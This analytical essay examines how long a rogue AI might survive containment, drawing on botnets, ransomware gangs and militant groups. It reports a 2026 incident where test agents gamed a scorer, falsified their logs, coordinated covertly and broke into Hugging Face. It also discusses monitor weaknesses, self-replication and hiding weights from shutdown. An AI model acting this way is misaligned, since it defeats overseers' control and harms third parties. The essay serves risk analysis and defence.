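The copy would also be easier to stop, because it depends on more companies. A model provider that recognized the agent's requests could block them, and the copy would then do nothing, much like a Sality machine without its operator. The hosting company could shut down the server, and a bank could stop the payments. The agent could get around these measures by switching to another provider, paying in cryptocurrency or using a model with public weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites Emotet as an example of the harm such agents might do to society.

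The worm that Guan and colleagues built combines the two approaches. Its copies on weak machines depend on somebody else's model, but that model runs on stolen GPUs, so no company can cut them off by closing an account. Defenders could still disable many of these copies at once by finding the few machines with GPUs.

Text files are also easy to change, which matters for Segerie's premise about selection. An agent may add a note to its own files, and if the note happens to help it spread, more copies will carry the note. Selection could produce agents that spread more and survive longer, but only within the limits of the model they call. The forum post therefore predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, from scams, spam and wasted computing power. It describes the copying of weights as the greater danger, because a model that could copy its weights on its own might also be capable enough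 to take over.

### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The best evidence on coordination comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. One of them, Hjalmar Wijk, had suggested two years earlier that rogue AIs might be hard to shut down fully.

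The attack developed roughly like this:

1. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full ability.
2. By its creators' estimate, 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them set up a message board inside an internal service that supplied software to the agents.
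3. About 1,200 agents found the board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this concerned ways to trick the program that scored the test.
4. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scoring. On 10 July one of them found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.
5. On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to administrator access in several parts of the company's systems.

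About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual protections against hacking.

The agents' division of labour looked rather like a criminal group's. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and some recipients passed parts of their work to others. The agents built shared tools and made rules to keep out of one another's way, though they still argued and duplicated work.

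Unlike LockBit's affiliates, the agents helped one another without pay, and some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test. Destroying members' trust worked against LockBit but would probably have had little effect on these agents.

But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive. Some crashed their own runs while gathering information for the others, and they didn't need to find hardware for their model because OpenAI was running it. The replication experiments show what agents can do when told to copy themselves, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no such order and broke into another company for a purpose that had little to do with persistence.

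### How OpenAI found the agents and stopped them

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The main events were:

- 27 June: A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
- 5 July: The agents' heavy use had made the software service crash. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access and took the service offline. An earlier message board disappeared with it, though the people leading the response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.
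- 12 July: A large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time. METR does not know why.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.
- 19 July: A new alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' stored files and connected them to the attack. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.
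- 23 July: OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked up the weights.
- 29 July: It shut down one more version of the model, which it had only just found.

The agents kept going for more than three weeks after the first of these alerts, but for most of that time nobody was trying to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed the earlier signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The three weeks are therefore mostly evidence of neglect, like Aum's years of preparation.

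The better measure of persistence starts on 20 July. From that date, OpenAI needed three days to shut down nearly everything and nine days to find the last version of the model. It owned the computers and employed the people who understood them. Police chasing the same agents across rented servers would lack those advantages, but the agents might have struggled to get onto such servers and stay there.

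It is less clear who ended the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models. But many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had already stopped by the time the company cut off access. The remaining agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. Losing its coordinators may have weakened the group, but hundreds of other agents stopped with them, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the coordinators from the effect of losing the others.

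### Earning enough to keep running

There is little evidence that agents can support themselves financially. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Four short runs by one model can't settle the question, and a model that was willing to steal might have done better.

An agent needs fairly little money to keep running. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen model at $1–2 an hour, or about $8,800 to $17,500 a year. Sality's operator is known to have stolen just under $19,000 a year, enough to run one copy at the higher price or two at the lower one. An agent with LockBit's income could have afforded thousands of copies, though it would have had to compete with AI companies for the hardware.

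An agent can also do without money if it steals what it needs, as Guan and colleagues' worm did in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details they had found online and another company's rented server, which they had broken into. But OpenAI still paid to run the research model.

### Hiding from investigators

The agents in the July incident put a good deal of work into falsifying their own records. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, the logs of what each agent had reasoned and done. At least 96, or about 7%, contained entries that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials. The agents left their reasoning readable in the transcripts, and it suggests they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators.

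METR may have missed some concealment. Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. These agents made mistakes and sometimes accepted the explanations of the agents they were reading about. The investigators' agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

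Unlike bin Laden, who gave up fast communication to stay hidden, the agents sent 70,000 messages in about five days. The messages let them organize a large attack quickly but also gave investigators a detailed record once OpenAI retrieved the board. METR's assessment of AI companies earlier in 2026 also found that agents might start a small rogue deployment but would struggle to keep it going under investigation.

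### Recovering from setbacks

The agents quickly replaced methods they lost. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents found another way to communicate within two days after OpenAI took the software service offline on 5 July. OpenAI's own dates put the new message board on 8 July, three days after the shutdown. The difference may come from the pause in testing, since OpenAI did not restart its cybersecurity tests until 7 July, and the agents needed about a day from then. Emotet's operators needed ten months to return, though they had to rebuild a whole network rather than a message board.

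The habit of leaving messages may also have survived the loss of the first board. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model while agents were already using that board. If the model learned from this that leaving messages was useful, deleting the messages would not have removed the habit. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or stop using it.

The agents also left behind keys and code from the earlier break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. Stolen access passes from one ransomware group to the next in a similar way. Defenders who stop a set of agents therefore also have to find and cancel the keys and accounts those agents collected.

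None of these agents is known to have retrained its own weights to avoid recognition, as Segerie imagined, or to have produced a more capable successor. They changed their tools and tactics but not their underlying model. Because nearly all the attacking agents still used one research model, OpenAI could stop most of them simply by locking up that model's weights. If those weights had been public, as Qwen's are, OpenAI could have cleared the agents from its own systems, but anyone with suitable hardware could have started new ones.

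## What the cases show together, and a graded definition

Five of the eleven operations in the table lasted at least nine years after capable opponents first made a serious attempt to end them, if Conficker counts as a worm without an operator. The count starts at that attempt, so Sality's time is nine years rather than 23.

| Case | Time survived | Strongest action against it | What survived that action | Largest known harm |
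|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | about 9 years (2017–2026) | Takeover of its peer-to-peer network, 2026 | Infected machines; the operator, still free but cut off from them | About $150,000 stolen |
| Conficker | operators' control: months; worm: at least 11 years | Worldwide blocking of its domain names, 2009 | The worm, on nearly a million machines six years later | No agreed total |
| Emotet | about 2 years (2021–2023), ten months of it offline | Seizure of several hundred servers, 2021 | The operators and presumably their code | No firm total; gave Ryuk ransomware access to networks |
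| StealC | at least 5 months (2026) | Server seizures in June and November | Developer, customers and software | Stolen passwords; no total |
| Mirai's code | about 10 years (since 2016) | Conviction of its authors, 2017; seizure of four variants, 2026 | The published code | Many large websites hard to reach for most of a day |
| LockBit | nearly 4 years (since 2022) | Operation Cronos, 2024 | The alleged leader, the name and a much smaller group | At least $500 million in ransoms |
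| ALPHV | about 3 months (2023–2024) | FBI seizure of its sites | Core group and affiliates | About $3.1 billion from one attack |
| Evil Corp | at least 9 years (2015–2024) | Charges and sanctions, 2019 | The alleged leader and his circle, in Russia | At least $300 million extorted |
| Al-Qaeda | 25 years (since 2001) | Invasion of Afghanistan; killing of two leaders | A weak leadership and some strong affiliates | 2,977 killed on 11 September 2001 |
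| Aum's weapons program | weeks (1995) | Raids by about 2,500 officers, then mass arrests | The religious group, under watch | Probably just over 50 killed or badly hurt in one attack |
| NotPetya | days | None in time | The officers behind it | About $10 billion |

Several of these times are minimums, because LockBit, al-Qaeda and Mirai's code were still active in 2026. Most of the long-lived operations also became much weaker. Mirai's code is a clear exception, since the four variants that police disrupted in March 2026 had infected over three million devices, several times as many as the original botnet.

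ALPHV, al-Qaeda, Aum and NotPetya each caused more than $1 billion in losses, or killed or badly hurt more than 50 people, in a single incident. Of these, only al-Qaeda lasted more than a few months under pursuit. Eleven cases are far too few to establish a general pattern, especially since people know about most of them because they were unusual.

### What famous survivors can't tell a forecaster

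Sality and al-Qaeda show that an operation can persist, but not that a typical one will, because operations that fail early get much less attention.

Looking only at groups that are active today also misleads, even if nobody picks the famous ones. Suppose that 100 groups form every year, of which 90 last one year and 10 last ten years. At any moment, about 90 short-lived groups and 100 long-lived ones are active. An active group picked at random will be long-lived 53% of the time, although only 10% of the groups that form are long-lived.

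Selection also distorts explanations of why groups survive. Sality had a peer-to-peer design and an operator who apparently lived in Russia, but those two things can't fully explain its long life, because GameOver Zeus had both and lasted less than three years. To measure how much a peer-to-peer design helps, a researcher would have to compare all peer-to-peer botnets, including the forgotten ones, with all other botnets.

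Armed groups are better documented than botnets, but the share that fail in their first year still ranges from 25% to 74% across the eight datasets Phillips compared, and those datasets miss groups that the police stopped early. Records of rogue AI agents will probably have the same gap, because a company that stops an agent within an hour may never mention it, whereas an agent that survives for a year will be widely reported.

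### Ten years at 6.7% a year

Surviving a decade sounds impressive, but it doesn't require good odds of escaping for ever. Let *h* be the chance that opponents eliminate a group in any given year, and suppose that *h* stays constant. The group lasts ten years with probability (1 − h)¹⁰. If that probability is 50%, then

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

A group facing this risk would have about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years, as al-Qaeda has. Even if opponents eliminated 20% of groups every year, about 11% would last a decade (0.8¹⁰). At that rate, fairly effective police facing 100 groups would still leave about ten long-lived ones for people to write about.

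The assumption of a constant risk is wrong for armed groups, because about half of them fail in their first year. If the survivors then face a 6.7% risk of failure each year, about 27% of all new groups last ten years. The risk may fall after the first year because groups learn to protect themselves, or because the weak groups fail first, which makes the remaining ones look hardier even if none of them has learned anything.

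A rogue AI might also be most vulnerable at the start. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a highly capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. If this is right, the survival of a 25-year-old organization is weak evidence about whether an agent would survive its first week.

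### Fifty cells and one flaw

If each of 50 independent cells has a 90% chance of elimination within a year, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If instead all 50 share one flaw, and opponents have a 90% chance of finding and using it, the chance that at least one survives is 10%.

Most real networks probably fall between these extremes. Let *c* be the chance that opponents find a flaw that ends every cell at once, and suppose that otherwise each cell faces an independent 90% risk of being eliminated. The network then survives the year with probability (1 − c)(1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about 50% if *c* is 50%. Doubling the number of cells to 100 adds less than half a percentage point, while halving *c* to 25% raises the chance to about 75%. An operator would therefore gain more from making the cells different from one another than from adding cells.

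Independent cells also don't last long if nothing replaces them. With the same 90% risk each year, the chance that any of the 50 remain is about 40% after two years and 5% after three.

Shared weaknesses hurt defenders as well. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its AI monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks got past all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. If each trial had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in a thousand would get past all ten. Running the same monitor again adds little protection against an attack it cannot detect.

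### When cells found new cells

A network that replaces its losses can last much longer. Suppose that each cell founds new cells at an average rate *b* and that opponents eliminate each cell at an average rate *d*. Let *q* be the chance that a single cell and all its descendants eventually disappear.

1. Opponents eliminate the cell before it founds another with probability d/(b + d).
2. It founds another cell first with probability b/(b + d). There are now two cells, and both lines have to die out, which happens with probability q².

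Putting these together gives

q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) · q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. If *b* is greater than *d*, one cell dies out with probability d/b, and *N* independent cells all die out with probability (d/b)ᴺ.

For *b* = 1.2 and *d* = 1, a single cell's line dies out 83% of the time. The chance that every line dies out is about 16% for a network that starts with ten cells and about 0.4% for one that starts with 30. Defenders therefore have a real chance of seeing a ten-cell network die out by chance, but if they wait until it has 30 cells, they will almost certainly have to change the rates to stop it. Raising *d* from 1 to 1.2 would be enough to make the network die out eventually.

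Even when extinction is certain, it can take a long time. If *b* is 0.9 a year and *d* is 1, a network of 1,000 cells takes almost 70 years to shrink to an expected size of one. Conficker seems to have lost machines slightly faster than it infected new ones, and it was still around more than a decade later. So a long life does not show that an operation can add cells faster than it loses them.

### Cases that break the formulas

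None of the cases fits these formulas well. One problem is that opponents work harder once an operation does serious harm. For Aum, *d* was close to zero until the Tokyo attack and then suddenly very high. An AI that grew quickly or hurt many people would probably provoke a similar change, so its early growth would overstate its chances.

The assumption of independence fails even more often. Sality's two networks shared a flaw that CrowdStrike calls permanent, StealC's scattered servers ran the same control panel, and Maersk lost almost all of its domain controllers at once. In each case, having many copies helped much less than the formula for independent cells implies.

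The growth formula also assumes an unlimited supply of places to start new cells. Botnets that copied Kimwolf's method competed for the same devices, so each one's growth limited the others'. SocGholish had far more room to grow, with over a million compromised websites available to it, according to Security Point Break (2026). An AI that needs powerful GPUs would run out of places to spread much sooner than malware that needs only a poorly protected website.

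Finally, not every survivor can start a new organization. Three members of Aum hid for over 16 years without starting one, and bin Laden could hardly lead the one he had. Hiding lowers *d* but usually lowers *b* as well. The formula treats the two rates as separate, which makes it too easy to imagine a network that is both well hidden and growing fast.

### Five grades of uncontainable

There seems to be no standard scale for how uncontainable an AI is, so the one below is a rough proposal. Its cut-offs of one and five years are arbitrary.

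| Grade | What the operation survives | Evidence that would place an AI there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A serious attempt by one company or one country to end it | Agents keep running although their developer, or one country's police, has made shutting them down a priority |
| 2 | A coordinated takedown by several countries or companies, with the operation active a year later | The same model is at work a year after police seize its servers and cloud companies close its accounts |
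| 3 | Five years of sustained pursuit | Investigators keep finding the same model or its successors, and the agents pay for or steal their own hardware |
| 4 | Sustained pursuit, while growing | The number of copies, or of chips they use, rises from year to year although removals continue |
| 5 | Measures that do great damage to the societies that take them | Exercises in which such measures fail; signs that agents control their own power supply or keep dormant copies |

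Aum's weapons program doesn't reach grade 1, because one country's police ended it once they tried. NotPetya has no grade, since it was over before anyone could attempt a takedown.

Sality reaches grade 1. It survived the piecemeal seizures that began in 2017, but its operator lost control in the first fully coordinated takedown. Conficker's operators also reach grade 1, because they got around the first attempt to block them but lost their main channel to a worldwide coalition within months. ALPHV survived the FBI's seizure and chose to close less than three months later. It did $3.1 billion of damage in that time, so an operation with a low grade can still do serious harm.

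Emotet reaches grade 2, and StealC probably will if it is still active in the middle of 2027. Conficker also reaches grade 2 if the worm is judged separately from its operators. LockBit is the hardest to place. It has survived nearly four years of pursuit, so it would reach grade 3 if the cut-off were three years instead of five, though the group is now much smaller than it was.

Evil Corp and al-Qaeda's leadership fit grade 3, and both are weaker than they once were. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, would fit grade 4 because it has gained territory against an army too weak to remove it. Against a stronger state, JNIM might reach only grade 2 or 3. Mirai's code also fits grade 4 in a sense, because it has spread to far more devices since its creators' conviction, but the botnets built from it come and go.

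Mirai shows why it matters what is being graded. A model's published weights might likewise deserve grade 4 even if no group of agents had survived anything.

### Where today's AI agents fall

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 do not reach grade 1, since OpenAI shut them down within days of connecting them to the attack. METR's assessment of four AI companies earlier that year supports a similar conclusion.

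Grade 1 may be getting harder to reach as companies improve their defences. Axios reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI now reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, about an incident it already understood, and agents that learned to hide their reasoning might not trigger the monitor. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them.

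An AI wouldn't need to be brilliant to reach the middle grades. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and personal devices. He thinks the swarm would be hard to eradicate. It might reach grade 3 or 4. He separates this scenario from the more dangerous case of a capable, deeply embedded AI that resists human control.

### Electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the internet

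No case has clearly reached grade 5. Al-Qaeda comes closest, because it survived a very expensive war in Afghanistan, but Americans at home kept their electricity and hospitals throughout. The measures people have discussed against a rogue AI would take such things away from the people they are meant to protect.

Vermeer examined what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. At full strength the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which might destroy small components. There are several reasons to doubt that it would work:

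- A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse.
- One detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.
- Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike and respond in kind.
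- The pulse would probably wreck power grids. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, people might lose more of their ability to fight than the AI did.

Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. That seems right, at least for an AI that people could reach in any other way. If they know which data centres it uses, for example, they can cut the power to those.

Shutting down the internet sounds simpler, but it has no master switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

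1. The largest network companies could withdraw the routing information that tells traffic where to go. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.
2. Governments could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired, but an AI could keep a list of the numerical addresses and not need the names.
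3. People could physically disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, by one count, and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Each of these would at best slow the AI or stop it from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organize that work without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and many factories would struggle to function.

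### Setting an AI to catch an AI

Vermeer considers specialized AI tools more likely to work, though nobody has built them for this purpose. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

The hunter would have one important advantage, which is that its owners could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue might have to steal its hardware one machine at a time. But to win, the hunter might need as much independence as its target, and people could then lose control of it too. A built-in off switch would help them keep control, but the rogue might find and use it. Digital vermin would also slow down everyone else's computers.

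### When a costly measure is worth taking

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 responses shut down a single data centre at most. Class 1 responses restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down a cloud company's servers across a region or disconnecting parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as electricity. He expects this would probably affect billions of people by interrupting their food, water and medical care, and he would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control.

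He suggests that governments should move to a higher class once the AI is causing about as much damage as the measure itself would. This threshold seems too low for a measure that may fail. In an invented example, a shutdown that costs $1 trillion and has a 20% chance of stopping the AI is worth its cost only if success would prevent more than $5 trillion of damage.

If the AI really threatened everyone's survival, even a small chance of stopping it could justify an enormous sacrifice, but it would be hard to know early enough that the threat was real. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before any Class 2 measure is used but admits that people may not be able to reach it quickly. His framework doesn't solve this problem because it leaves out how to detect and verify an incident. He also reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so the two sources are not fully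 independent where they agree.

Even a shutdown that worked might have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when it finds reports that governments are restoring the network. The AI might then run very slowly, but it would be active and would have information about how people had stopped it. His surest remedies are to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and network equipment. He doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

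### Making drastic measures cheaper

Preparation can change what counts as very costly. A country with food reserves and hospitals that can work offline could disconnect its networks for a week with much less harm. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to disconnect, and that an AI considering escape would have to take that threat more seriously. He also proposes giving power plants physical shutdown controls that no software can bypass.

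Axios describes a 2024 proposal by CNAS for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. If an AI depended on such chips, people could also disable it without shutting off power to a whole region. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without such controls would keep running.

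## Whether the comparison carries over to AI

Of the operations that lasted for years, only al-Qaeda is known to have done catastrophic harm in a single incident, and none came near to ending human control over the world's future. Someone might conclude that a rogue AI would follow the same pattern. The inference goes like this:

1. Botnets, ransomware gangs and hunted organizations have survived for years against capable opponents.
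2. Most of the long-lived ones did limited harm.
3. A persistent rogue AI would resemble them in whatever kept the harm limited.

Conclusion: a persistent rogue AI would probably do limited harm.

The first two premises fit the record fairly well. The third is doubtful and faces six objections. Some suggest that an AI would be more dangerous than the human groups, while others suggest that it would be easier to stop.

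### Limited harm may reflect limited aims

Most of these groups never tried to cause a catastrophe, so their record is poor evidence of how hard it is to cause one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups have existed and none caused a catastrophe. If all 100 tried, and each had even a 3% chance of success, they would all fail only about 5% of the time, so causing a catastrophe must be hard. If only two tried, both would fail about 5% of the time even if each had a 78% chance of success. The real record looks more like the second case, since LockBit, Evil Corp and Sality's operator wanted money.

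An AI might want something else, and it could also do harm without any harmful aim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying they "did exactly what they were trained to do." Misra was arguing that the agents had not gone rogue, but if he is right, fairly ordinary training and instructions were enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack another company.

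Developers may also not know what they have trained an AI to do. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that a safety measure had caused this behaviour. The measure was training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads.

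The best reply to this objection is Aum Shinrikyo. It wanted mass death and mostly failed, so limited aims can't explain all of the limited harm. Developers can also test a model in thousands of situations before anyone deploys it, which nobody could do with Aum's leader. And an AI that wanted to survive might limit the harm it does for the same reasons some criminals do. But Aum is a single case, and it struggled with physical tasks that a cyberattack doesn't involve. The objection mostly succeeds, because the record is decent evidence that an AI with modest aims could last a long time without doing great harm, but very weak evidence about an AI with ambitious ones.

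### States tolerated what they could bear

Sality survived partly because hardly anyone thought stopping it was worth a major effort. An AI that did much more damage would face far more determined opponents, so it may not last as long as botnets have. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and that an AI botnet could cause billions of dollars in damage. If he is right about the damage, governments would try much harder to stop that botnet than they did to stop Sality.

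However, an AI could avoid this by doing little harm at first. An agent that paid for its servers and did odd jobs online would look rather like a small company and might not even be breaking the law. After a few quiet years, officials could make the same inference from limited harm, this time using the AI's own record, and conclude that nobody needed to worry.

How dangerous this patience would be depends on how fast the AI could grow once it stopped being harmless. Let τ be the time its opponents need to organize a full response, and *d* the time in which its capacity for harm doubles. By the time they are ready, that capacity has grown by a factor of

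2^(τ/d)

If capacity doubles every year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 during a six-month response, and the delay hardly matters. If it doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 64. Six months would be quick for an international police operation. Even OpenAI, working on its own computers, needed almost a week to find the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, according to Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US*.

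The effort put into finding an escaped model would also depend on whose model it was. A company whose private model escaped would probably spend heavily to find it because its reputation would be at stake, but a model with public weights has no owner with the same reason to act.

The objection is probably right about an AI that does visible harm and grows slowly, but it fails for one that avoids attention until it can grow quickly.

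### A gang cannot copy its best member

Most of LockBit's affiliates never earned anything, and the group had no way to give them the skills of its best hacker. An AI could run copies of its most capable version on any suitable hardware it found, and each copy would have the same skills from the start.

Copies of an AI can also build on one another's attempts, whereas a gang that loses its best hacker usually loses most of what he knew. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that when one copy of the AI worm built by Guan and colleagues failed to break into a machine, other copies tried again, each with a fresh line of reasoning, until one succeeded. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, describes a similar test by Anthropic researchers, in which a series of copies of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware. Each copy inherited notes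 on what the previous ones had tried.

More copies would need more hardware and be easier to detect. Renting GPUs for 1,000 copies of the smaller Qwen model would cost between $8.8 million and $17.5 million a year. If each copy has a 1% chance of attracting notice in a given month (an invented figure), the chance that none is noticed that month is 90% for ten copies, 37% for 100, and almost zero for 1,000.

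Identical copies also help defenders study a rogue AI. If its weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run the same model and learn what it tends to do and what fools it. Police had no comparable way to study LockBit's leader.

The Anthropic study somewhat weakens the point about hardware. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across them. The model ran, but it processed only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Kimwolf's operators had already shown that criminals can infect large numbers of such boxes, and few owners would notice a slow program running on one.

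But 0.39 tokens a second is only about 34,000 tokens a day. If breaking into a server took a million tokens (an invented figure), this model would need about a month, while a model producing 50 tokens a second would need less than six hours.

The researchers also tested whether an AI could spread across eight simulated devices of this kind. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, the researchers had made the devices easy to get into, and GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on them rather than itself. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a small model can spread this way unaided, although the researchers estimated that small models could have the ability by the end of 2026.

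An AI could have many hidden copies that think very slowly, or fast ones that need hardware whose loss somebody is likely to notice. Bin Laden faced a similar choice between staying hidden and acting at scale. Being able to copy skill gives an AI an advantage over any gang, but the AI would still have to make that choice.

### Competing with richer users for computing power

A forum comment from July 2026 makes an economic case against self-sustaining rogue AIs, and other people have extended it. The argument is roughly this:

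1. A rogue AI has to rent or steal computing power that other people also want.
2. What it can earn depends on how capable it is compared with its competitors. Someone with GPT-3, a model from 2020, could have made a fortune in 2011. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 today would lose to people using better models.
3. Companies, governments and professional criminals can use the best models, while a rogue AI would often have to run a weaker one.
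4. Large companies also pay less for each answer their models produce, because they serve many customers on the same hardware.

Richer users would outbid a rogue AI for rented hardware, and human criminals with better AI would take over badly protected machines before it could.

Running a large model on rented hardware seems to cost much more than buying access to it from a provider. daily.dev's *Why Self-Hosting AI Models Is a Bad Idea* puts the rent for hardware that can run Kimi K2.5, a large public model, at $8,000 to $35,000 a month, and access through a provider at $300 to $800. These figures are rough and come from a summary on a news aggregator, but economies of scale make it believable that renting hardware costs more. A rogue AI could also buy access, but the provider could then cut it off.

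Rogue AIs may also find it harder to compete. Clark reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing power will become more expensive as AI improves. If a single H100, a widely used AI chip, could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about $29 an hour, roughly 15 times the current price of $1.90. A rogue AI that earned $5 an hour could afford to rent an H100 at today's price but not at $29. Patel expects prices to stay high only until robots make chips much cheaper to produce.

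The usual reply is that capable models keep getting cheaper to run. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a single GPU with a model from 2025, and in Air and colleagues' tests the smaller Qwen model copied itself more often than the larger one. But a rogue AI's competitors get the cheaper models too, so it gains no earning advantage over them. Cheaper models mainly help it with tasks that don't depend on being better than anyone else, such as breaking into a server that hasn't been updated for years.

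A better reply is that companies have no use for some of the hardware, such as a TV box that runs a model at 0.39 tokens a second, though other botnets may still compete for it. Stolen hardware also costs the thief nothing. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 report in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Criminals who compete poorly can also survive, as Sality's operator did for years on a very small income.

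Competition for computing power is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a rogue AI would grow large, though it gives little reason to doubt that one would survive. This lends some support to the original inference, because an AI surviving on hardware nobody else wants would struggle to do great harm.

### What an AI could do with ten years at large

Sality's machines used a protocol with the same weaknesses for 18 years, and nothing suggests that the botnet was more dangerous in its twentieth year than in its fifth. An AI could spend that time writing better tools, collecting stolen passwords and perhaps training a successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI systems may soon be able to design and train more capable successors on their own. A rogue AI that could do this might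 start out harmless and become very dangerous by its tenth year.

The reply is again that a rogue AI would have a tiny fraction of the computing power that AI companies have. Anthropic expects available computing power to set almost the whole pace of progress once models can fully improve themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*.

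Suppose ability is measured in points, and an AI needs ten more points to cause a catastrophe. If companies' models gain five points a year and the rogue AI gains one, the companies' models would reach that level in two years and the rogue AI in ten. Defenders would then have eight years to use the stronger models to find the rogue AI, or at least to protect whatever it might attack.

This reply is weaker if progress depends more on good ideas or data than on computing power. Segerie worried about this in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* because he thought developers of public models were somewhat behind in computing power but not far behind in technique.

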